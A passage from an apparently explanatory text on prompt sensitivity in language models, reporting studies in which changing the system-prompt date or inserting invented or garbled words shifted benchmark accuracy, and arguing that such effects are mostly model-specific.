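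Readable text can have the same sort of effect. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt, the hidden text that a service places before a conversation. They tested nine open models with every date in 2024, on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. These are the extremes from a whole year of dates, and typical variation was smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on one test, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.78% of the average, about the same as when the researchers reworded the system prompt.

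A model can read "June 26, 2024", but there is no sign that the meaning of the date caused these changes. No date was consistently better. Across two models on the same test, a given date moved both in the same direction 51% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues found the same lack of agreement with invented words, where the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Accidental effects therefore seem to be specific to one model, so they do not explain well why some strings, such as Duan and colleagues' garbled problems, work on models the search never used. An effect that is consistent across models needs a shared cause. That cause may be a few words, such as "No extra text" in the gibberish prompts for GPQA, with the rest of the string contributing nothing.
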